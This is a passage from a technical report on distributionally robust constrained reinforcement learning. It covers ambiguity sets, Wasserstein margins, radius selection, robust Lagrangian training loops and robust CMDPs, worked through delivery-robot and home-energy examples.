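By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √r times the standard deviation of g across scenarios. The bound is exact unless the radius r is so large that reaching the bound would require a negative frequency for some scenario. The robot's costs have a standard deviation of 1.85, and a distribution with 10% crowded trips has a chi-square divergence of 0.0025/0.05 + 0.0025/0.95, or about 0.053. With that divergence as the radius, the worst case is 0.925 + 0.229 × 1.85 = 1.35.

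Radii from different papers are not always comparable. Gotoh and colleagues define total variation without the factor of ½, so a radius of 0.05 in this report equals 0.10 under their definition.

### Why sets that agree on one shift disagree on others

All four sets give 1.35 because the robot has only two kinds of trip, and the engineer chose each radius so that the share of crowded trips could rise to at most 10%. Suppose instead that the crowded trips consist of busy pavements, which make up 4% of all trips and cost 7, and street markets, which make up 1% and cost 17. Their average cost is still 9, but the four sets now give different worst cases. The table uses the same radii, and its last column shows how common a scenario could become in deployment if it made up 0.1% of training.

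| Ambiguity set | Radius | Worst case with two kinds of trip | Worst case with street markets | New limit for a 0.1% scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 2 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.2% |
| Chi-square | 0.053 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 0.8% |
| KL | 0.021 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.3% |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 5.1% |

The differences come from how each set treats rare scenarios. Under total variation, moving 5% of all trips to street markets is as large a shift as moving them to busy pavements. Under KL and chi-square, the move to street markets is larger because they are rarer. A density ratio limit of 2 caps street markets at 2% of trips, which is too strict if one new contract could send the robot to markets every day.

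The choice of set also affects which policies pass. Suppose two policies both cost 0.5 on routine trips, but one costs 2.6 on busy pavements and 17 in markets, while the other costs 5 and 7.5. Both have a training average of 0.75 and meet the budget of 1 for a density ratio of 2. Under total variation with a radius of 0.05, both exceed the budget, with worst cases of about 1.57 and 1.10. Gotoh and colleagues prove that for small radii, the increase from the training average to the worst case depends on the range of costs under total variation, on their standard deviation under KL and chi-square, and on the gap between the mean and the lowest cost under a density ratio. They warn that a decision optimized for one set can be more fragile under another than a decision made without considering robustness.

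For an existing policy, the engineer can calculate the largest radius at which the policy still meets the constraint, instead of choosing one. The robot reaches its budget when 5.9% of trips are crowded. The radius is then 1.18 measured by density ratio, 0.009 by total variation, 0.0016 by chi-square divergence or 0.0008 by KL divergence.

### Scenarios that training never included

Like KL sets, density-ratio and chi-square sets of any radius contain no distribution that gives the loading bay positive probability. If P(ξ) = 0, the density-ratio limit P(ξ)/α is also zero, and χ²(Q, P) is infinite for any Q that gives ξ positive probability. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in a review also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, say a scenario "pops" when it has no training probability but gains some in the worst case, and is "suppressed" when it loses all its probability. Total variation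 sets allow both, but KL sets allow only suppression.

With a total variation of 0.05, the worst-case distribution can have 5% of trips go through the loading bay. At a cost of 20 per trip, the expected cost rises to 0.925 + 0.05 × 19.5 = 1.90, if the engineer includes the loading bay when finding max g. Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on total variation restricts Q to scenarios with positive probability under P, which would exclude the loading bay and bring the robot's worst case back to 1.35.

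Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence also changes which scenarios can appear. Distributions in the set KL(P‖Q) ≤ r can include new scenarios but cannot eliminate old ones. With r = 0.02, up to about 2% of trips can go through the loading bay. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) found that the worst-case distributions under this reversed divergence are sensitive to which outcomes the modeller declares possible. They preferred the more realistic worst-case distributions from Wasserstein sets.

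Engineers often replace P with a finite sample of scenarios, which makes the problem more common. If none of 20 sampled layouts is crowded, no distribution in a density-ratio, KL or chi-square set built around those layouts gives crowded layouts positive probability, even though P does.

### The Wasserstein margin

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how different two scenarios are. Imagine each distribution as a pile of sand spread over the possible scenarios. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. (This is the 1-Wasserstein distance. Other versions average a power of the distance moved.)

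Suppose the scenario is the number of people in the corridor. The robot meets nobody on routine trips, which cost 0.5, and 10 people on crowded trips, which cost 9, so each person adds 0.85. Doubling the share of crowded trips from 5% to 10% changes 5% of trips from 0 to 10 people, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 people. Doubling the crowd size instead, to 20 people on 5% of trips, gives the same distance. Both shifts raise the expected cost to 1.35. KL and chi-square sets exclude the larger crowds because the robot never met 20 people in training.

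To bound the worst case, let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, the most that the per-scenario cost can change per unit of distance:

|g(ξ) − g(ξ′)| ≤ L × distance(ξ, ξ′).

Take the cheapest way of moving P to Q, and let each training scenario ξ move to a deployment scenario ξ′. Then

E_Q[g] − E_P[g] = E[g(ξ′) − g(ξ)] ≤ L × E[distance(ξ, ξ′)] ≤ L r.

A policy therefore meets its budget for every distribution within radius r if

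E_P[g] + r L ≤ d.

For the robot with r = 0.5, the margin r L is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. A policy can meet the budget with a lower training average, less sensitivity to crowds, or both. If each person added 0.5 to the cost, a crowded trip would cost 5.5 and the training average would be 0.75. The margin would fall to 0.25, so the average plus the margin would be exactly 1.

Kuhn and colleagues show that the margin is exact when g is convex and Lipschitz and scenarios can take any real value. The worst case then moves a vanishing share of scenarios farther and farther. For the robot, that would mean 0.1% of trips with 500 extra people, which no corridor can hold. When scenarios have limits or the cost levels off, an exact formula can give a lower value:

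min over κ ≥ 0 of κ r + E_P[max over ξ′ of (g(ξ′) − κ × distance(ξ, ξ′))].

The inner maximum replaces each training scenario with the one where the policy's cost is highest after subtracting a penalty of κ per unit of distance from the original. Computing it requires searching over scenarios and estimating the policy's cost in each candidate.

Finding L can be harder than finding the worst mix. L is the steepest slope of the cost anywhere, so it may be huge if the robot can just pass through a 60-centimetre doorway but gets stuck in a 59-centimetre one. If the cost jumps at an exact threshold, no finite L exists. Comparing sampled pairs of scenarios gives only a lower bound on L, since steeper slopes may lie between the samples.

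Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this margin in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*. Their scenario consists of an electric car's departure time, arrival time and trip distance, with a distribution fitted to household travel surveys. They want the probability of exceeding the budget to stay below η for every distribution within a Wasserstein radius, and prove that it is enough to lower the expected-cost budget by

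r L + (largest possible cost − smallest possible cost) / (2√η).

An expected-cost constraint requires only r ≤ L. The second term is very conservative because, for any η below 25%, it exceeds the range of costs, so the condition can hold only if no episode could exceed the budget anyway. In training, Yuan and colleagues estimate the spread of costs from realised episodes, which gives a smaller margin that is only as reliable as the estimate.

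### What counts as a nearby scenario

A Wasserstein radius has no meaning until the engineer decides how to measure distance between scenarios. For the electric car, Euclidean distance on raw hours and kilometres would treat leaving an hour early and driving one kilometre farther as equal changes, even though the early departure might leave the battery half charged and the extra kilometre would hardly matter.

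The units used to measure distance can change the safety requirement. Suppose the delivery robot's scenarios also include the floor's friction coefficient, which is 0.8 when dry and 0.3 when wet. If distance is the change in the number of people plus the change in friction, a wet floor on every trip is at distance 0.5, so the set that allowed twice as many crowded trips also allows the floor to be wet all the time. If the engineer instead records friction as 80% and 30%, a wet floor on every trip is at distance 50, and the same radius allows a wet floor on only 1% of trips.

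A common default is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in training before measuring distance. This fails for features that didn't vary in training, because their standard deviation is zero and any change in them would be an infinite distance. It is better to decide how changes in different features compare. If one extra person counts as a distance of 1 and a wet floor as 10, a radius of 0.5 allows wet floors on up to 5% of trips.

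Straight-line distance can also mislead, because two starting positions on opposite sides of a shelf may be 30 centimetres apart but lead to completely different routes. For navigation tasks, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring distance along the shortest passable route. That would place the two positions far apart and probably make L much smaller.

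### Setting the radius

An engineer who estimates P from a log of real trips can choose a radius large enough to cover the sampling error. For n independent trips sorted into m kinds, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives an approximate radius based on the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The radius is this number divided by n for a chi-square set, and half of that for a KL set. With 1,000 trips of two kinds, the KL radius is 3.84/2,000, or 0.0019. The set includes mixes with up to about 6.4% crowded trips and has a worst case of 1.04, so the robot may be over budget even without any shift.

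With 20 kinds of trip, the radius grows to 0.015, because the set has to contain the entire true distribution with 95% confidence. A smaller radius is enough to bound one policy's expected cost. Kuhn and colleagues describe results in which one degree of freedom is enough for an approximate confidence bound on an expected cost, however many kinds of scenario there are.

A radius based on sampling error justifies a claim only about the distribution that produced the log. The radius shrinks towards zero as the log grows, but if the log covers only spring, recording more trips does not reduce the difference between spring and December crowding.

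Past shifts are better evidence about future ones. The company could measure how far each earlier month or site differed from training and use the largest distance as the radius. If the earlier sites and the next one were equally likely to come in any order, the chance that the next site's distance exceeds the largest of n earlier distances is at most 1/(n + 1), or 5% with 19 earlier sites. This assumption is doubtful for consecutive months, and it fails if the company is expanding into a new kind of city.

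Measured distances also contain noise. Even if nothing has changed, a sample of n trips of m kinds has an average chi-square divergence of (m − 1)/n from the distribution it was drawn from. For 200 trips of 20 kinds, that is 0.095, almost twice the divergence produced by doubling the crowded trips. The engineer can reduce the noise by merging similar kinds of trip or collecting trips over longer periods. If an earlier site contained a scenario that was absent from training, its KL divergence from the training distribution is infinite, so a KL set is the wrong choice.

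Experts can rarely judge whether a KL divergence of 0.02 is plausible, but a site manager may know that crowded trips will stay below 10% and loading-bay trips below 2%. The engineer can use these limits directly, which gives a worst case of 88% routine trips, 10% crowded trips and 2% loading-bay trips, with an expected cost of 0.44 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.74. With more complicated limits, finding the worst mix is a small linear program. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) covers information from several sources by combining Wasserstein and divergence sets with moment sets, which fix or limit averages such as the number of people per trip. The combined worst case is harder to compute, and the paper develops approximations for it.

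A guarantee based on an expert's limit depends on the expert being right, unless the company can enforce the limit. The dispatch software can enforce a 10% limit on crowded trips by refusing them once they reach 10% of the total, provided that it recognizes a crowded trip in advance.

Gotoh and colleagues object to choosing a confidence level such as 95% before seeing its effect on performance. They recommend solving the problem for several radii and plotting the expected cost against its sensitivity to shifts. For a constrained policy, the useful plot shows how much reward the policy loses as the radius grows, though it gives no evidence about which shifts will occur. If the robot's routine trips have a cost of 0.5 each, its crowded trips may have a cost of up to 10.5 each as long as their share stays at 5%. If their share can double, the limit falls to 5.5, and if it can triple, to about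 3.8. Allowing for a doubling lowers the limit by 5, while allowing for a tripling lowers it by only about 1.7 more, so testing only a narrow set tells the company little about how much reward it would lose with a wide one.

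## Training a policy to meet the budget for every scenario mix in the set

A policy's worst mix depends on its own costs. If training makes the delivery robot gentler in crowds, the worst mix may move its weight from crowded trips to wet ones. An engineer who wants a policy that is feasible for a whole ambiguity set U therefore has to recompute the worst case while the policy learns. The training problem is to

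maximize E_P[R] subject to E_Q[g] ≤ d for every Q in U.

The reward still averages over the training distribution P. Only the budget has to hold throughout the set.

### The training loop

Each round adds one step to ordinary Lagrangian training:

1. Run episodes with the current policy and estimate its cost g(ξ) in each kind of scenario.
2. Find the mix Q* in U with the highest expected cost.
3. Raise λ in proportion to the excess of that cost over d, or lower it if the cost is below d, but never below zero.
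4. Improve the policy on E_P[R] − λ E_Q*[g].

The robot has a cost of 0.5 on routine trips and 9 on crowded ones, which make up 5% of trips. If the set lets any scenario become twice as frequent, crowded trips make up 10% in the worst case. Ordinary training measures a cost of 0.925, which is under the budget of 1, and lowers λ. The robust loop measures 1.35 and raises λ. It also changes where the policy reduces cost, because the average reward still weights crowded trips at 5% and routine trips at 95%, while the worst-case cost weights them at 10% and 90%. Relative to the reward on the same trip, the penalty for a near-collision is therefore 2λ in a crowd and about 0.95λ on a routine trip.

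Step 4 can treat Q* as fixed, even though Q* depends on the policy, because a small change in the policy changes the worst-case cost and the cost under the current worst mix by the same amount (Danskin's theorem). This holds only if there is a single worst mix. If two mixes tie, reducing the cost of one may raise the cost of the other, and the loop can alternate between them. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), which trains predictors rather than policies, moves the group weights gradually instead of jumping to the worst group each time.

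Noise in Step 1 causes two problems. First, a small batch of trips drawn from P may contain no crowded ones. Running equal numbers of episodes in every kind of scenario and applying the weights afterwards avoids this. Second, the maximum in Step 2 tends to select scenarios whose costs were overestimated. Suppose 20 equally likely layouts each have an expected cost of 0.9, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. If scenarios may become ten times as frequent, the worst mix contains only the two layouts with the highest estimates, which average about 1.39 by chance alone. λ then rises although every layout is within budget. Choosing the two layouts from half the episodes and estimating their cost from the other half removes this upward bias.

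KL and Wasserstein sets contain infinitely many mixes, and each mix adds a constraint. In *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) train the policy on a short list of constraints. They then search for a constraint that the policy violates by more than a tolerance, add it to the list, retrain, and drop any constraint whose multiplier has fallen to zero. Under their assumptions, this ends after finitely many rounds with every violation within the tolerance. In their example, an aircraft sprays a field and each point of the field needs its own dose, so the constraints differ in their cost functions, not their scenarios. But multiplying each scenario's cost by Q(ξ)/P(ξ) turns a mix Q into a cost function, so the same procedure should work for mixes of scenarios that P includes.

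An engineer who cannot sort episodes into scenarios can use the episode costs alone. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adjusts its multiplier using the CVaR of recent episode costs instead of their mean. A policy that keeps this CVaR within budget meets the budget for every mix in the density-ratio set with the same α. However, it also gives up reward to avoid high costs that arise by chance within a scenario, even though a change of mix would not make them more likely within that scenario.

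### A budget for every task or prompt

The largest ambiguity set contains every mix of the training scenarios, so Q* puts all its weight on the worst one. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) uses this set to train a policy that will later adapt to new tasks. The policy must meet the budget in every task before it adapts. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, each update uses the task with the largest violation. Xu and Zhu therefore report the highest cost across test tasks rather than the average.

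Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, make a similar change for language models, where the scenario is the user's prompt. A learned cost model gives safe answers scores of zero or below and unsafe answers positive scores, and the usual constraint requires the average score to be at most zero. A score of −10 on one prompt can offset a score of 5 on another, which they call safety compensation. They started from a model whose average met the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer. When they counted negative scores as zero, so that safe answers could not offset unsafe ones, the number of unsafe answers fell.

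*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the average constraint, arguing that enforcing a limit on every answer lets the single worst violation dominate training and makes it brittle. The same objection applies to enforcing the budget in every scenario, especially if one scenario is infeasible or its estimated cost is wrong. An ambiguity set of moderate radius reduces the problem by spreading the weight over several scenarios, but it no longer guarantees that each scenario meets the budget.

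### Choosing a policy at the start of each episode

If the robot tosses a coin before each trip to choose between two policies, its expected cost in every scenario is the average of theirs, and so is its expected reward. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) and *Double Duality* (2024) use this fact to make constrained training a convex problem. The worst case over an ambiguity set preserves convexity. If the robot uses the first policy with probability a, then

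max E_Q[a g₁ + (1 − a) g₂] ≤ a max E_Q[g₁] + (1 − a) max E_Q[g₂],

because one mix has to serve as the worst case for both policies at once.

Blending two infeasible policies can even produce a feasible one. Suppose one policy has an expected cost of 0.6 under a rainy mix and 1.4 under a crowded one, while another has expected costs of 1.4 and 0.6. Each exceeds the budget of 1 under one of the mixes, but choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected cost of exactly 1 under both.

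Convexity matters because Lagrangian training replaces the constraint with a weighted penalty on cost. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves that this leaves the optimal value unchanged if the agent may draw a policy at random for each episode and some policy satisfies every robust constraint with slack. The paper's algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current multiplier and updating the multiplier, then returns all the policies it found, to be drawn at random. The paper considers uncertainty in the transition probabilities, and for general uncertainty sets it has no efficient way to find the best policy for a given multiplier. This step is easier with scenario mixes because, once λ and Q* are fixed, it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the weight on cost depends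 on the scenario.

Most engineers deploy only the last neural network, which the guarantee does not cover. Averaging the parameters of several networks produces a new policy with no bound on its costs. Choosing a network at random at every step is not equivalent to choosing one at the start of each episode. A robot that passes an obstacle on the left in some episodes and on the right in others may hit it if it keeps switching sides within an episode.

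If the policy observes the scenario and the full state, a single randomized policy can reproduce the blend. In each state, it averages the original policies' action probabilities, weighted by how often each policy visits that state. When the scenario is hidden, those weights may have to differ between situations that look the same to the policy, and memory helps it tell them apart. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) learn safety estimates that depend on both the physical state and the agent's belief about its task, but they limit the probability of entering unsafe regions rather than an expected cost.

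Gradient training can also get stuck. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) construct a problem with only two possible sets of transition probabilities, one worst for the objective and the other worst for the constraint. The objective and constraint gradients cancel at a policy that is not optimal, even with the multiplier fixed. A policy that cannot observe its scenario could get stuck for the same reason. Kitamura and colleagues also proposed an algorithm to avoid this, but they have since withdrawn its guarantee and report that the robust constrained problem is NP-hard.

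Some methods keep switching policies during deployment. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the multipliers keep cycling after training, so the agents follow a different policy in each run. A simpler remedy needs only two networks. If the trained policy has a worst-case cost of 1.2 and a more cautious one has 0.6, using the cautious one on a third of trips lowers the worst case to at most 1. Ni and Kamgarpour blend a cautious policy with a more rewarding one in this way when the agent meets a new task.

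### Tightening the nominal budget

It is simpler to keep ordinary training and lower the budget. If no mix in the set can raise the expected cost by more than Δ, any policy that satisfies

E_P[g] ≤ d − Δ

is feasible for all of them. Training then needs no scenario labels and no search for the worst mix, but Δ has to be large enough for whatever policy it produces.

For the delivery robot, a total variation radius of 0.05 and a maximum of 10 near-collisions per trip give Δ = 0.5. If the training budget is lowered by Δ and routine trips average 0.5 near-collisions, crowded trips may also average only 0.5. The robust loop allows crowded trips to average 5.5 because it uses the policy's actual range of costs. Lowering the training budget only to that policy's overall average of 0.75 would not be enough, because training could reduce near-collisions on routine trips instead of crowded ones.

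Recomputing Δ for the current policy each round corrects the test, and λ then changes exactly as in the robust loop. But the policy update still weights scenarios by P, so it puts no extra weight on reducing costs in crowds. Tightening works best when costs vary little between scenarios, or when the engineer has a reliable bound on how much they can vary.

Xu and Zhu prove a similar trade-off for policies that adapt to each task. Their method can either keep every task within budget, with its reward measured against that of the best policy for a smaller budget, or exceed the budget by a bounded amount, with its reward measured against that of the best policy for the full budget. The reduction in the first case equals the bound on the excess in the second. This margin contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so it may be far too large to use as an actual budget reduction.

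### Electric-car trips in a Wasserstein ball

In a home-energy study, Yuan and colleagues combine tightening with a search for bad scenarios. Their controller runs a heat pump, a home battery, several appliances and an electric car charger in a simulated house in Wellington, New Zealand. The reward is the negative of the electricity bill and battery wear. One cost measures by how many degrees and for how many hours the house is outside a comfortable temperature range. The other measures how far the car's charge is below 80% at departure. Each episode lasts seven days, and the budget for the charge shortfall is 0.05 of a full battery per day, or 0.35 per week.

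The weekly shortfall C should exceed its budget d with probability at most η = 0.10, for every distribution of trips within a 2-Wasserstein radius r of the one fitted to travel surveys. (The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average squared distance moved. It is never smaller than the 1-Wasserstein distance.) The proof replaces this requirement with a lower expected-cost budget:

1. The Wasserstein margin gives E_Q[C] ≤ E_P[C] + r L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of C.
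2. If C always lies in a range of width 2B, its variance under any Q is at most B².
3. Cantelli's inequality says that the probability of exceeding the mean by more than u is at most B²/(B² + u²). With u = B/√η, this equals η/(1 + η), which is below η.

It is therefore enough that

E_P[C] ≤ d − (r L + B/√η).

But no policy can satisfy this if an episode could exceed the budget, because B/√η is larger than the range of possible costs. With η = 0.10 and a lowest possible cost of zero, B/√η is 1.58 times the largest possible cost. The car's battery cannot fall below 20%, so its shortfall could reach 0.6 per day, or 4.2 per week. B/√η is then at least 6.6, while the budget is only 0.35.

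In training, Yuan and colleagues replace B with the standard deviation of recent weekly costs. The proof does not cover this, because the standard deviation may be larger under another distribution in the ball. The ball does limit the increase. Moving from P to Q changes C by at most r L in root mean square, so the standard deviation can rise by at most r L. If σ is the true standard deviation under P, an offset of

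r L + (σ + r L)/√η

would be sufficient. In the study, r L is about 0.10 for a week, so this offset is at least 0.42 even if σ is zero, which is still over 0.35. A proof along these lines would need a radius below about 0.0083, compared with the 0.01 they used.

The value of L is also doubtful. Yuan and colleagues calculate it from the charging rate and the car's energy use per kilometre, but their simulator rounds times down to whole hours. Leaving at 7:59 instead of 8:00 can reduce charging by an hour, or about 10 percentage points, and no finite L allows such a jump.

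At the start of each day, the training loop draws a trip from the fitted distribution, then searches within distance r of it for one with a higher predicted cost. The radius r corresponds to a shift of about 15 minutes in one departure or 5 kilometres in one trip. The loop updates the multiplier by comparing the costs of these trips with the tightened budget. That budget already allows for a shift, so the method partly counts the shift twice.

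### What the runtime guard contributed

A guard checks every action before the house carries it out, both in training and in deployment. If an action would leave the car with too little charge to reach its 80% target by departure, the guard makes the car charge instead. The car can gain about 10 percentage points per hour, so with three hours left it needs a charge of about 50%. The guard's formula uses the actual departure time, so a real house would have to know when the driver plans to leave. A similar rule adjusts the heat pump to keep the temperature comfortable.

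With the guard active, both Lagrange multipliers stayed at zero throughout training, so the cost constraints had no direct influence on the policy. On data from 2024 with imperfect forecasts, the controller cost 3,266 New Zealand dollars a year, and the car reached its target every day. A rule-based controller also met every requirement, at a cost of 3,575. A conventional controller that replanned each hour cost 2,683. Yuan and colleagues classify it as infeasible because the car missed its target on four days and the house was outside the comfort range for 1,443 hours. But this controller exceeded the weekly comfort budget in 3.8% of weeks and the weekly charge budget in none, so it met both chance constraints.

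Removing the tightening and the scenario search but keeping the guard left missed targets at zero and the hours of discomfort almost unchanged. Removing the guard led to 122 missed targets a year and more than eight times as many hours of discomfort.

Yuan and colleagues ran a stress test without the guard's charging rule to see what the policy had learned about charging. The trips still came from the fitted distribution.

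| Training method | Annual cost (NZ dollars) | Days below target | Share of weeks over charge budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3,143 | 214 | 0.127 |
| Tightening, no scenario search | 3,028 | 205 | 0.090 |
| Neither | 2,997 | 245 | 0.177 |
| Expected-cost constraint | 2,883 | 288 | 0.654 |
| Fixed penalty instead of a multiplier | 2,944 | 258 | 0.062 |

Tightening alone roughly halved the share of weeks over budget, from 0.177 to 0.090, and reduced the number of days below target by 40 (p = 0.032). The version with neither tightening nor the scenario search apparently keeps the margin for tail risk, since the plain expected-cost constraint is listed separately and has a far higher rate. Adding the scenario search made no detectable difference, and the full method ended above its limit of 0.10. The fixed penalty had the lowest rate but left the car below target on more days than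 the full method. These results show how the methods control tail risk on familiar trips. A search for harder trips should help mainly when the trips change, so this test provides little evidence of its value in that case.

Yuan and colleagues did test changed trips, but with the guard turned back on. They moved the median departure 2.6 hours earlier and the median return five hours later, and made the median trip 3.1 times longer. The new distribution is about 26 radii from the fitted one. Every controller that was feasible under nominal conditions still had at most one day below target, while the conventional controller went from 5 such days to 14.

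The ambiguity set cannot explain this result, because it does not extend anywhere near 26 radii and the rule-based controller, which has no ambiguity set, also passed. The changed trips are also less demanding than you would expect from the distance. A typical car now returns at about 20:30 and leaves at about 6:00, so it is home for about nine hours, and charging from 20% to 80% takes six. A controller that knows the departure time and reserves enough hours can charge the car in time without having trained on such trips, and the rule-based controller has its own correction for reaching the charge target.

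The robust controller's annual cost rose by 7.0% under the shift, compared with 8.7% for the version without tightening or scenario search. That version already cost less under familiar trips, although the difference was not statistically significant. Applying the percentage increases to those costs gives about 3,380 dollars after the shift, against 3,500 for the robust controller. Yuan and colleagues report no test with shifted trips and the charging rule off, the combination that could show whether robust training itself protects the budget.

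## Training against uncertain transition dynamics

Training against a set of scenario mixes assumes that the cost of each scenario stays the same. Worn tyres and other changes in dynamics break that assumption. The robust constrained Markov decision process (robust CMDP) covers such changes by treating the transition probabilities as uncertain. A transition kernel is a complete table of the probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and the ambiguity set K usually contains every kernel within some radius of a nominal one, such as the simulator's. The policy has to satisfy

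max E_p[C] ≤ d, where the maximum is over every kernel p in K.

Most work on robust CMDPs also uses the worst-case expected reward, the minimum of E_p[R] over K, whereas the training methods for scenario mixes average reward over the training distribution.

### Rectangular sets

For an arbitrary set of kernels, even approximating the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular. This means that each state and action has its own set K(s, a) of allowed next-state probabilities, and every combination of choices from these sets is an allowed kernel. An imaginary adversary can then choose the worst probabilities for each state and action independently.

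This splits the search for the worst kernel into one small problem per state and action, as *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes. If G(s) is the worst-case expected cost from state s, then

G(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [c(s, a) + γ max Σ p(s′) G(s′)],

where the maximum is over the distributions p in K(s, a). Starting from any guess for G and applying the equation repeatedly gives the answer. With 100 states, four actions and two possible distributions for each pair, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ kernels, but each round needs only 400 comparisons.

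Because a rectangular set lets transitions vary independently across states, it can also include kernels that no real scenario produces. Suppose a car accelerates along a straight and then brakes for a bend. On a dry road, it reaches the bend at high speed 90% of the time, and 2% of those arrivals end in a lane departure. On ice its wheels spin, so it reaches the bend at high speed only 20% of the time, but 60% of those arrivals end in a lane departure. At low speed it always stays in lane. The expected number of lane departures is therefore 0.018 on the dry road and 0.12 on the icy one. A rectangular set that includes both surfaces also includes a dry straight followed by an icy bend, where the expected number is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With a budget of 0.15, the policy is feasible on either surface but violates the robust constraint.

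The 0.54 figure is right if the road can have patches of ice, but the constraint is far too strict if the whole road freezes or none of it does. Kitamura and colleagues describe two weaker forms of rectangularity. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses transitions separately in each state but jointly for all actions there, which does not help the car because the straight and the bend are different states. An r-rectangular set builds every transition from a few shared distributions, so changing one distribution changes every transition that uses it.

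A radius applied to each transition also allows a much larger shift than the same radius applied to each episode. If the adversary can redirect 1% of transitions, it can interfere at least once in 63% of 100-step episodes.

### Why changed starting states remain a problem

*Fuz-RL* (2026), a method for robust CMDPs, varies the kernel but draws every starting state from one fixed distribution. This usual formulation gives no protection against a change of starting states. In the earlier problem with starts A and B, each episode lasts one step, so transitions have no effect on its cost. When 20% of episodes start at B, the policy that goes fast from B half the time meets the budget of 1.2 for every kernel, whatever the radius. Its expected cost rises to 1.5, above the budget, when half the episodes start at B.

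In longer episodes, training against a set of transition kernels may incidentally help with shifts in initial states. If the adversary can push the robot into a narrow aisle, training gives the robot some incentive to be careful there. But the constraint weights the cost in that aisle by the small probability of being pushed into it, and far more episodes may begin there after a power cut.

With a rectangular set, an engineer can add the missing protection cheaply. The equation for G does not contain the initial-state distribution, so a single kernel is worst from every starting state. The engineer can compute G once and require

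Σ ρ(s) G(s) ≤ d

for every starting distribution ρ in a second ambiguity set. This covers changed starts and changed dynamics together. Training still has to find a policy that meets the requirement. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that in a rectangular problem without a budget, some policy is optimal from every start, but a shared budget removes that property here just as it does when the kernel is known.

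### Putting the scenario into the state

An engineer can turn a shift in scenarios into a shift in dynamics by adding one artificial step to the start of each episode. The episode begins in a dummy state with no cost and a single action. The first transition draws the scenario ξ, which stays part of the state until the episode ends. An ambiguity set of scenario mixes then becomes a set of distributions for that first transition, while all other transition distributions stay fixed. The set is rectangular because only one state-action pair has an uncertain transition distribution. With discounting, the extra step multiplies every later cost by γ, so the budget d becomes γd.

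The conversion also works in the other direction when the uncertain dynamics stay the same throughout an episode and the engineer can list the possibilities. If ξ includes the road surface, the transitions for each surface are known and only the surface is uncertain. The surface then cannot change between the straight and the bend, so the car's worst case falls from 0.54 to 0.12. For gusts of wind or patches of ice, ξ would have to describe every gust or patch, so a kernel set is usually simpler. Neither approach covers a kind of wear that the engineer left out of both sets.

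After the conversion, evaluating a policy takes only one calculation per scenario, but finding a good policy can be much harder if the policy cannot observe ξ. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy for a finite list of kernels is NP-hard. In their two-kernel example, gradient descent that starts at a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 stays close to it, although another policy achieves 0.1. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also finds problems in which robust evaluation is easy, but optimization is NP-hard and gradient methods can stop at a poor policy.

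### One worst case for reward and another for cost

The transition kernel that most reduces a policy's reward may not increase its cost. An example adapted from *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequences. The paper constrains a utility, which is converted here to a cost.

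Suppose a robot in a busy aisle earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. At each step, it tries to leave with probability u, and an attempt succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. A successful attempt gives it one step elsewhere, with no reward or cost, before it returns. If m is the overall chance of leaving at each step and γ = 0.5, the expected discounted number of steps in the aisle is

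1 / (0.5 + 0.25m).

This number is both the reward and the cost. The worst case for reward is m = 0.75u, where attempts to leave succeed often, and the worst case for cost is m = 0.25u, where they succeed rarely. To stay within a budget of 17/9, or about 1.89, the robot has to try to leave at least 47% of the time.

An engineer who checks the budget only under the kernel that is worst for reward would accept a policy that tries to leave just 16% of the time, even though its worst-case cost is 1.96. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, criticizes an early algorithm for computing the worst case for either the reward or the cost, and proposes training against the kernel that minimizes reward minus λ times cost. This objective includes both, but the kernel that minimizes it need not have the highest cost. In the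 aisle example, whenever λ is below 1, that kernel makes leaving easy, which gives the lowest possible cost. The engineer therefore has to maximize cost separately to check the budget.

### The dispute over strong duality

Lagrangian training assumes that pricing the cost correctly is equivalent to enforcing the budget. The formal version of this assumption, strong duality, is that

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ),

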